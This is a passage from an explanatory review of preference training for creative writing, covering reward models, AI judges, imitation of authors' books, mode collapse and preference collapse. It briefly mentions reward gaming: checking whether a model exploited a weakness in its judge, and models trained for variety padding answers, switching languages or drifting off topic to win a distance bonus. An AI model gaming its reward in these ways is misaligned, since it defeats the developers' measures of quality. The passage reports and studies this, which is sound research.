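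| Wrong | −1.5 | −1.0 |

The weighting is meant to concentrate training on confident mistakes and on correct answers that the model has not yet mastered. If all four verdicts in a group are right, the model learns nothing from ordinary GRPO, because none is better than average. With the weighting, if two of the four are confident, those two get a reward of 0.5 and the uncertain ones get 1.5, so the average is 1. Training then makes the confident verdicts less likely and the uncertain ones more likely, although all were correct. This probably helps to prevent collapse, but it also rewards the model for being uncertain.

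To train the story writer, RLCS turns the judge's choices between pairs of stories into a reward for each story. It picks one story from each group at random as a reference and gives each of the others +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. This takes little computation, but the rewards are crude because when the reference happens to be the best or worst of its group, all the others get the same reward.

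The story-writing model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra pretraining on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. It was first trained to imitate about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, then trained with GRPO. People compared its stories with those of other systems on 300 new prompts.

| Opponent | RLCS won | Tied | RLCS lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model after imitation only | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
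| GRPO with a standard reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The comparison with the model's starting point is the most informative because it isolates what reinforcement learning added. The standard reward model was only slightly better than chance, so a policy trained on it was not hard to beat. Unlike Gemini, RLCS had special training on this format. In a separate test, the full system won 58.9% of comparisons with a version that weighted all rewards equally.

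People did the final judging, which is an advantage over the caption study. But the paper calls them only "annotators", so it is unclear how independent they were of the screenwriters whose choices trained the reward. The win rates also aren't corrected for length, which is the first explanation to rule out given the experience with summaries and chat models.

### A trained reward model against an AI judge

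In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or buying a new car. The study, partly from the technology company Baidu, compares two rewards, both from language models.

One component was a standard reward model trained on 7,896 pairs of greetings. To label the pairs, one language model argued for a greeting, another argued against it, a third reached a verdict and a fourth reviewed the reasoning. Another component supplied examples of good greetings, which the researchers chose because users often clicked on and copied them.

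The other reward is an AI judge that follows written principles and marks each greeting 0 or 1. To improve the judge's instructions, the researchers had a model write bad greetings that were hard to tell from good ones. When the judge made a mistake, another model diagnosed the cause and suggested a correction, such as paying more attention to emotional flatness. The judge used the resulting instructions to supply the reward for GRPO.

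Human evaluators decided what share of each model's greetings was good enough.

| Training | Common occasions | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| SFT, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| SFT, then AI judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| AI judge without SFT | 95.0% | 92.4% |

Chance could easily explain the AI judge's lead over the reward model, though Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge yields demonstrably better writing. Its best results are ahead by only 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 greetings per test, so the leads would amount to two greetings and six. The practical argument for the judge is stronger, because it needed less preparation and worked without supervised fine-tuning. Training with the reward model did not converge unless the model was fine-tuned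 first.

The human standard was also modest. Evaluators rated five qualities from 1 to 3, and a greeting passed if its weighted average was at least 2. Creativity counted for 30% of the average, so a greeting could pass with the lowest mark for it. For example, 3s for language and cultural fit and 2s for emotion and content would bring the average to 2.15. The table therefore shows that small models can learn to write acceptable greetings, but not that they became inventive.

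The researchers scored every model with both automatic methods and with people, which is a useful check on whether a model had learned to exploit a weakness in the method used to train it. On common occasions, the model trained on the AI judge alone scored 96.6% with that judge, 92.4% with the other automatic method and 95.0% with people. The last two figures should have been much lower if the model had exploited a weakness in its judge.

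### Rewards learned from professional edits

All these rewards depend on choices between finished texts. If both texts are poor, the choice reveals little about what a good one would look like. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) raise this problem in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* and use editing to avoid it. Their data consist of 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and trained writers improved. They treat the edited version as better than the original, and each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10.

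The researchers trained reward models on these edits and fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find and rewrite weak phrases in a draft. They generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and used the reward model to pick the best version of each draft. They did not use the reward models for reinforcement learning.

Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of each text, with 1 as the best rank. The average rank was 2.26 for the first draft, 2.09 for a randomly chosen edit and 1.58 for the edit selected by the reward model. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the reward model to choose among the edits.

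The gap between two versions' scores also indicated how reliably the reward model predicted a writer's preference. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Overall agreement was 66%, which the paper's abstract presents as the rate at which experts preferred the selected text.

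The judges were separate from the reward model, but it may have helped the model that their backgrounds were similar to those of the people whose edits trained it. The researchers recruited the judges through leading programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), an advanced American degree in creative writing, and MFA students had made the edits.

The test also put little optimisation pressure on the reward. Choosing the best of 20 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2 nats, compared with 14 for OpenAI's larger summarisation policy. The experiment supports using such a reward to select edits, but does not show whether the reward would remain reliable if a policy trained against it for thousands of steps. There is reason for caution, because the reward did slightly worse than chance on StoryAlign's test of whole stories.

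Chakrabarty and colleagues then used a retrained version of the reward model to compare language models with people. They concluded that language models wrote far worse than trained writers, even when the prompt supplied detailed, original content. Recent models had median scores of about 7.0, compared with 8.6 for MFA students. But the researchers had added human writing to the reward model's training data with fixed scores, giving 10 to every paragraph by an award-winning author and 7.5 to every published paragraph by an MFA student. The gap therefore partly reflects the scores they assigned. A test with readers soon gave a different result.

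### Fine-tuning on an author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers, almost all from MFA programmes, with language models. Each worked from a detailed description of the content and had to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie.

The researchers first gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and examples. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors, without using labelers' choices or a reward model.

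Readers compared a human passage with a machine-written one without knowing which was which. The readers were the same 28 writers, who served as experts and never judged their own passages, and 516 college-educated members of the public. Together they made 10,920 judgments. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's passage.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
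|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The study emphasises odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. Its ratio of 8.16 for experts on style is the machine's odds of winning divided by the human's. Since the human's odds are the inverse of the machine's, the ratio is the square of the machine's odds, which are about 2.9 to 1, or a 74% chance of winning. The percentages for prompted models come from the same conversion. When experts judged writing quality after fine-tuning, the machine's win rate was between about 52% and 63%, allowing for the margin of error, so they did prefer the machine's writing, but only modestly.

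A companion study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, reports a sharper reversal. Expert judges preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, but preferred machine writing in 62% after the models were fine-tuned. The 131 lay judges preferred machine writing in both conditions. They mostly cited flow, clarity and ease of reading, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives.

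The fine-tuned models had no scorer to exploit, so the risk that they learned tricks is smaller than in the other studies. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts preferred the less detectable ones. Clichés and other measured features of style explained only 16% of that effect.

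With all readers pooled, the fine-tuned model won more than half of the comparisons on writing quality for 28 of the 30 authors. Models trained on more text did not do systematically better. Training a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author, not counting the human work of turning the raw text into a coherent novel.

The human writers, however, had the difficult task of imitating another author's voice, and they were competing against a model trained on everything that author had published. Readers compared the model with these writers, not with the authors they were imitating, so the study does not show that the model matched a Nobel laureate. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that the task still required original composition. That is fair for sentences and voice, but the prompts already contained much of the content.

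### Imitation and optimisation together

If imitating good writers works this well, it weakens one of the original arguments for RLHF. The quality of the examples limits what a model can learn by imitation, and an admired novelist's collected works set that limit far higher than the careless Reddit summaries used in 2020. Few labelers could write such good examples, but developers can use books that already exist.

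Imitation can also help because reinforcement learning can only promote writing that the model already produces occasionally. Suppose a model writes a passage in a distinctive literary voice once in 10,000 attempts. With eight samples per prompt, GRPO would sample such a passage about once in 1,250 prompts, and the reward model would then have to score it highly. Fine-tuning on books makes that kind of writing common before reinforcement learning begins.

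Still, the reader studies do not show that imitation improves literary quality more than optimisation does. Developers had already trained the prompted chat models on preferences, but for general usefulness, not for fiction. None of the studies made a fair comparison, which would train one copy of a model on an author's books and another against a good fiction reward, then show the same readers writing from both.

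Training with a reward can also improve on imitation alone. RLCS began by imitating published novels, and people strongly preferred the stories it wrote after reinforcement learning. The greetings study found a smaller gain of about five points when a reward model followed imitation, and training with an AI judge and no imitation stage did as well. A sensible next experiment would be to apply light reinforcement learning to a model fine-tuned on good books. However, a reward that favours conventional writing could train away the voice the model learned from those books.

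Imitation requires a body of work to copy, and many authors are suing AI companies over the use of their books. It also seems better suited to reproducing a voice than to coming up with ideas. The writers and models in the book study received the content of each passage in advance, so the quality of the result depended mainly on how they expressed it. A cartoon caption depends almost entirely on its idea, so a model that has learned the style of eight years of winning captions must still produce a new joke for each drawing.

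## Why trained models repeat the same jokes and stories

A model that has learned to tell a good joke can end up telling it to everyone who asks for one. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 study of repetition in language models, gives an example in which a model got the same request for a joke about coffee five times. It answered every time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

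Ordinary preference training does not discourage a model from repeating the same jokes and stories, because the reward model scores each answer on its own. The result is mode collapse, named after the modes, or peaks, of a probability distribution. A collapsed model may give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, and its answers to different prompts may also become more alike.

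### Measuring the loss of variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared summaries from a supervised model and an RLHF model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the Reddit posts and comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 study, then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the RLHF model's summaries better than the supervised model's. But the RLHF model's 16 summaries used far fewer distinct word sequences and were much closer to one another in meaning. The two models hardly differed on a test of how often the summaries contradicted each other.

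Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though by much less. This effect disappeared when the researchers used the same reward model only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, so the reward model alone does not explain it.

Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of variety in models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because the study's measures suit texts of about a sentence and those models gave longer answers. They also found that a heavier KL penalty reduced variety further. In theory it should increase variety, because it holds the policy closer to the more varied supervised model. But the theory describes the best possible policy, and a real training run may produce a different one.

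In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked at 26,000 open-ended questions from real users. They reported that a single model repeats itself and that models from different companies give strikingly similar answers. In their best-known example, as The Decoder describes it, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers fell into two main clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example and found no such pair of clusters, whether they plotted the answers, clustered them again or labelled what each one compared time to. They also object to the 2025 paper's baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. A better baseline would be the similarity between answers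 that many different people give to the same prompt. Some similarity remains unexplained, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using five plain requests such as "Tell me a story". They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words (three names, seven occupations and "lighthouse"). About half featured a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Most users would probably see less repetition because their requests are less open-ended, though Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts.

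Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, used 20 models and four languages. They measured the chance that two characters, drawn at random from a model's stories, share a name:

chance of a match = sum over names of c × (c − 1) / ( N × (N − 1) )

where c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the number of characters in all. With ordinary prompting the average was 7.3%, which is what one would expect from a writer who knew only about 14 names and used them equally often.

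These counts describe models only after their developers trained them to be helpful. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared models before and after that training, using the Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI. They sampled 16 stories for each prompt and estimated how many were effectively different. The pretrained model averaged 6.9 and the finished models about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time.

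The variety of words and phrases rose while the variety of stories fell. One of the finished models told the same few stories in different words, and its wording became more varied, rising from 0.23 to 0.80 on one measure. A check for repeated phrases would therefore have wrongly suggested that the stories had become more varied.

Some of the lost variety was probably not worth keeping, because a pretrained model's off-topic answers also count as variety. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate useful variety from variety that came from wrong answers. When they counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems, and 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Stories can't be filtered this way because they have no correct answers.

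### Labelers who prefer the familiar

The main explanation in *Verbalized Sampling* is typicality bias, a tendency of labelers to prefer familiar text among answers of equal merit. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before, and that text which is easy to process strikes them as truer and better. The study models the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

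where r_true is the answer's real merit, and the probability that a pretrained model gives the answer stands in for how typical it is. If α is above zero, labelers favour typical text.

The researchers estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how well typicality predicted helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. At the first estimate, if one answer's tokens are on average twice as likely as the other's, people will find the more typical answer more helpful about 60% of the time.

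Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Any positive α makes the power γ greater than 1, which makes the reference model's most likely answers even more likely. Suppose the model produces three equally good jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a power of 3 these become 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The least common joke falls from one answer in five to one in twenty, even though it is as good as the others.

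The evidence for the bias is weaker than the algebra. A clearly written answer is both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, so part of the fitted weight may reflect a preference for good writing rather than the bias. HelpSteer's raters were also judging how helpful an assistant's answers were, and an unexpected turn of phrase seldom makes an answer more helpful, though it can make a joke better.

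The fitted weight also cannot go straight into the formula, because the researchers fitted it to the average log-likelihood per token, and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With a β of 0.1, using 0.57 directly would give a power of 6.7, and the favourite joke would appear 97% of the time. But if each joke is 20 tokens long, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only about 0.03 on the total. The power is then 1.3, and the probabilities of the three jokes become 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17. With InstructGPT's much lighter penalty, a β of 0.02, the favourite would still reach 72%. Typicality bias may therefore matter a great deal or very little, depending on the penalty and the length of the text.

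### What the objective asks for

Even labelers with no bias towards the familiar could end up with a repetitive model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive this from the same formula by comparing two answers, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) × exp( (r_a − r_b) / β )

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the reference model's imbalance stays as it was. If the reference model tells one joke ten times as often as another that is equally good, the trained model will too. This ratio is the same for any value of β, so weakening the penalty doesn't change it.

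If two jokes have different rewards, the odds of the model producing the higher-reward joke rather than the other grow exponentially with the gap. At a β of 0.1, a gap of 1 multiplies those odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so a small β can nearly eliminate a minority's favourite joke.

Training amplifies errors in the reward model in the same way. If the reward model scores one of two equally funny jokes 0.3 higher, the best policy at that β multiplies that joke's probability relative to the other's by 20. Reward models often misjudge pairs of good stories, so this should happen frequently in creative writing, even if the labelers have no bias.

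GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective itself causes collapse, so a better training algorithm would only get closer to the collapsed policy. The objective does allow plenty of variety, though, when β is large or the gaps between scores are small, but developers often choose a small β.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) studies how collapse develops during training without a KL penalty. In their simplified model, the push on each outcome is its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a policy tells joke A half the time, joke B 30% of the time and a dud 20% of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. But A gets a push of 0.10 and B only 0.06, because the policy tells A more often. A's lead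 over B therefore grows as training continues.

Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable. In this example it slows, because the advantages of A and B shrink towards zero as the dud disappears. A KL penalty would restore A and B to their original ratio if training went on long enough to reach the best policy.

### The examples used in fine-tuning

Neither of these accounts explains why the lighthouse keeper is called Elias. Hamilton and Mimno searched for the source in Olmo 3, whose training data are public. The table shows how often four of their words appear per million words of text.

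| Word | Stories by the four models | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in later training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The two names are far more common in the later training data than in novels, but the models use them much more often than either. Of the 78,958 stories in that data, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. These made up 3.0% of the stories in supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% among the preferred answers used for DPO and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. Most of the other stories were poor examples for a commercial assistant to follow, and they included a good deal of fan fiction and some adult humour. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but have not tested, that training steers models away from adult material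 and other people's characters, which leaves the inoffensive lighthouse stories as the safest ones to copy.

Hamilton and Mimno found which documents contain the words, but they did not retrain Olmo without those documents to see whether Elias disappeared. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore claim too much when they describe this work as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents.

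The missing step could be that the objective magnifies small differences. An increase from under 4% of stories to 88% multiplies the odds of a lighthouse story by a little under 190. At a β of 0.1, this would take a reward gap of 0.52, which corresponds to 63 in 100 labelers preferring a lighthouse story to the alternatives. This is only an illustration, because the share of such stories in the data is not the same as the model's starting probability of writing one. But it shows that a small set of examples can dominate even when labelers have no strong preference for them.

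The names also suggest that typicality bias is not a complete explanation. Raising a pretrained model's probabilities to a power should favour names that are common in its pretraining data, and Elara hardly appears there. The name more likely spread from one language model to another. It is almost absent from published novels but common in the later training stories, many of which come from logs of conversations with ChatGPT. If earlier chatbots often used the name, models trained on their stories would too, including models from rival companies that used similar data. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models have probably used such data.

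Karouzos and colleagues' results also suggest that the training examples are a cause of the repetition. They followed two lines of Olmo 3 models through the same three training stages, with different data for each line. The table shows how much the variety of meaning in the models' outputs changed at each stage, averaged over 15 tasks, in percentage points, with the pretrained model's level set at 100%.

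| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think models, which reason in writing before they answer, were trained on examples from only two other language models and lost most of their variety during this training. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model but learned from a wider range of sources, which restored some variety before DPO removed much of it. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety on average, but their stories were no better than the pretrained model's.

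The reinforcement learning behind these figures used answers that a program could check, so the figures do not measure the effect of RLHF in the original sense. The model learned from comparisons during the DPO stage, and how much variety that stage removed depended on how much was left after training on the examples.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen and Llama models of many sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time", then recorded features such as the main character's name, the place and the genre. Larger pretrained models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger chat models wrote less varied ones. Variety also fell as the researchers added examples in their own fine-tuning runs.

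In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) seem to report the opposite. They fine-tuned four models on people's answers to three large surveys and on people's solutions to programming problems. They measured how often two of a model's answers matched, relative to how often two people's answers did. On the surveys, answers from three of the four models initially matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's answers. On the programming problems, some models started out too uniform and others too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. With enough examples, the ratios moved close to 1, whether they had started above or below it.

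The two studies' different results can be explained by their training examples. Answers from thousands of survey respondents vary more than a set of tidy answers from a couple of chatbots. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model how varied its examples are as well as what they say, and it does so better with more examples. Skobelev and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that the gap in matching rates cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's. Their experiments did not include stories, but the bound applies to any text.

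The repetition of the coffee joke therefore plausibly has all three causes. Fine-tuning on examples makes the model tell a few jokes more often than others, labelers perhaps slightly prefer those jokes because they are familiar, and the objective turns a slight advantage for one joke into near certainty that the model will tell it. No experiment has yet varied the three causes separately in one model to measure how much each contributes.

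### Asking for several answers

The simplest remedy is to change the request. *Verbalized Sampling* asked a model for five jokes together with the probability of each. Instead of the mugging joke, the model gave five different ones, including one about a coffee that gives you a "latte love" and one about a sad coffee called "depresso". The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to any request, and a typical set of five jokes contains five different ones.

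Across several models, variety of meaning, scored from 0 to 100, was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high with the method as with a direct request. Much of that gain comes from asking for more than one answer.

| Type of writing | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, gives nearly 90% of the improvement for jokes and about 60% for stories. Human raters scored pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The averages were 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for the list and 3.01 for the list with probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that asking for all the answers in a single prompt produced the most varied set, and that none of their 18 models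 was the most varied on every question.

Asking for answers with a stated probability below 0.1 or 0.01 pushes a model towards less common ones, which asking for a plain list cannot do. But the probabilities should not be read as measurements. The model in the example gave the latte joke a probability of 0.18 and left out the joke it had told five times out of five.

Prompting for variety in this way lowers quality somewhat. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, asking for probabilities lowered quality scores by 4.3 points in smaller models and 2.7 in larger ones, while asking for a plain list lowered them by 2.2 and 1.1. Versions that had the model reason first, or spread the request over several turns, avoided most of the loss and improved the larger models' writing. The study's reported 25.7% improvement in human evaluation measures how different the poems were, not how much people liked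 them.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fix the repetition through prompting alone. Their test was narrow, since they only stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering. Springer and colleagues provide better support because they asked for several stories at once and found that variety rose but stayed well below that of the pretrained models.

A program can reduce a single kind of repetition, such as reused names, by keeping count across many requests. Mozo Quesada and colleagues first tried forbidding the usual names, but the models began overusing other names, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. In their more successful method, the model writes a story with blanks for the names and proposes several sets of names with probabilities. The program then favours sets that have seldom appeared before. This cut the chance of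 a name match from 7.3% to 0.4%, and the names stayed nearly as natural as before. However, the method takes extra calls to the model and changes only the names, so different stories can still have the same kind of character, such as a lighthouse keeper.

### Training for variety

Developers can also change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called MARA, which gives good but unlikely answers just enough extra reward to make them as common as the likeliest good one. From their formula, the addition for an answer y is

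extra reward = β × log( π_ref(likeliest good answer) / π_ref(y) )

when the two have the same original reward. With the three jokes at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the rarer ones get an extra 0.05 and 0.09. That is enough for the best policy to tell each joke a third of the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Their method needs a threshold for what counts as good, and it gives an outstanding joke no more credit for quality than a decent one if both are above the threshold. This is harmless when answers are either correct or incorrect, as with proofs, but fiction readers care mostly about the difference between decent and outstanding. Long answers are also less probable than short ones simply because they have more tokens, so without a correction the extra reward for improbable answers would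 favour length.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by the share of sampled answers with the same outcome. If six of eight answers tell the mugging joke, the other two each tell a different joke, and all have a reward of 1, the six count as 1.33 each and the other two as 8 each. Training then makes rare outcomes more common until each outcome's share is proportional to its reward. The drawback is that a joke half as good as the best one should still appear half as often. The researchers tested the method on reasoning problems and molecules, where a program can tell whether two outcomes are the same. Two stories are almost never identical word for word, so somebody would first have to decide when they count as the same story.

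Other methods avoid that decision by measuring distance in meaning. DivPO, a variant of DPO, trains on pairs in which the preferred answer is both good and unusual. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, which gives one model six numbered roles and has each role answer the same prompt. If an answer's quality score passes a threshold, it earns a bonus that grows with its distance from the nearest of the other five. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave about 18 different shades before training and 40 afterwards.

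The threshold matters because distance is easy to fake. Models trained for variety have switched languages, padded their answers or drifted off the subject, and MoDA also subtracts points for excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting. It sets the threshold from five answers by the original model:

threshold = lowest score + α × ( highest score − average score )

where α is now a setting that the developer chooses. If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3, so an answer worse than the original model's average can still earn the bonus for being different. MoDA's average on seven general tests nevertheless rose by 10.3 percentage points, and it produced much more varied answers than DivPO. Those tests cover subjects such as mathematics and following instructions, so they do not show whether readers would enjoy the more unusual stories. The quality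 score itself comes from a reward model, which may take an original story for a bad one and deny it the bonus.

Springer and colleagues intervene much earlier, in pretraining. They add short descriptions of topic, setting and characters to the pretraining documents, so that the model learns to write a description first and then a text to fit it. Later fine-tuning changes how the model writes from a description but not which descriptions it chooses. A model with 2.5 billion parameters trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between a normally fine-tuned model and the pretrained model, and its writing was similar in quality to the normally fine-tuned model's. The developer has to describe the pretraining documents and train on them from the beginning, so the method offers little to anyone working with an existing model.

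## Whose taste the reward model learns

A model that can write in many styles still needs a reward to learn which ones to favour, and that reward is based on particular people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues described the people whose preferences were used for InstructGPT, and wrote that their training procedure had aligned the model to this specific group rather than to human values in general.

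The paid labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, so the model also learned OpenAI's preferences. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and they were also a narrow group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

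The eventual readers might not belong to any of these groups. A customer could use the model to write for its own users, and labelers could not see where a text would be used. Ouyang and colleagues note that a customer may want to keep users on its platform as long as possible, which the users may not want.

To save money, the researchers had only one labeler judge most comparisons. If a labeler rejects an ornate paragraph, the record doesn't show whether the paragraph was bad or the labeler dislikes ornate prose.

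### Mistakes, near ties and tastes

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, selected comparisons that several people had judged from the Reddit summary data in OpenAI's 2020 study. For a post about dating a married man, all 22 labelers chose the same summary. For a question about a road trip, they split 11 to 11 between two similar summaries.

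When labelers split evenly between two summaries, they may have been careless, found the summaries equally good, or had firm but opposing preferences. Errors from carelessness cancel out over many comparisons, but a difference in taste would reappear if the same people judged again.

Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, chosen by how much labelers had agreed. They measured how well each model's scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries, on a scale where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

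| Comparisons used in training | Coherence | Consistency with source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Balanced mix | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on the balanced mix also gave the most accurate predictions of labelers' choices on new pairs, and training on the low-agreement set gave clearly the worst. The model learned most about factual consistency from the high-agreement pairs, probably because people agree easily about a wrong fact. It learned more about organisation and choosing what to include from the balanced mix. Dropping disputed pairs, as the tests of fiction did, reduces noise but can also change which qualities a reward model learns.

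A reward model that gives each text a single score can learn very little from pairs that split labelers evenly, even if every labeler had a firm and lasting preference. The poor result for low-agreement pairs therefore does not show that those pairs were merely noisy.

Researchers need to know who made each choice to separate taste from error. InstructGPT's test on unseen labelers could not separate the two. If two-fifths of the labelers in every group liked ornate prose, a reward model trained on four groups would predict the fifth group's choices about as well as those of the four, but it would mispredict the choices of that minority in every group.

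For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and preferences, and linked each person's answers to their ratings of 21 language models. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Participants agreed much less on the importance of creativity and of reflecting the user's values. Reflecting the user's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. People seem to agree on what makes an answer competent but differ on what else they want from it.

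### How training enlarges a majority

Suppose 60% of readers prefer a plain version of a passage and 40% prefer an ornate one. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The table shows how often the trained policy writes plain prose, calculated with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

| Plain prose in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
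| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |

The policy matches the readers' preferences in only one cell, where the reference model writes both styles equally often and β is 1. With the same reference model and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the policy would write ornate prose about once in 640 million answers.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse". They stress that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better data alone will not prevent it. The causes are the reference model's habits and a small β, both of which also contribute to repeated jokes. If the reference model writes plain prose only 20% of the time, that habit outweighs the majority's preference at β = 1 and even at β = 0.5.

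Their correction replaces the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability widely. Training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − log π(y|x)

and the best policy is then

π(y|x) = exp( r(x, y) ) / sum over all answers y′ of exp( r(x, y′) )

This is the usual solution with β set to 1 and a reference model that assigns every answer the same probability. In the example, it gives 60% plain prose and 40% ornate, whatever mix the starting model produced.

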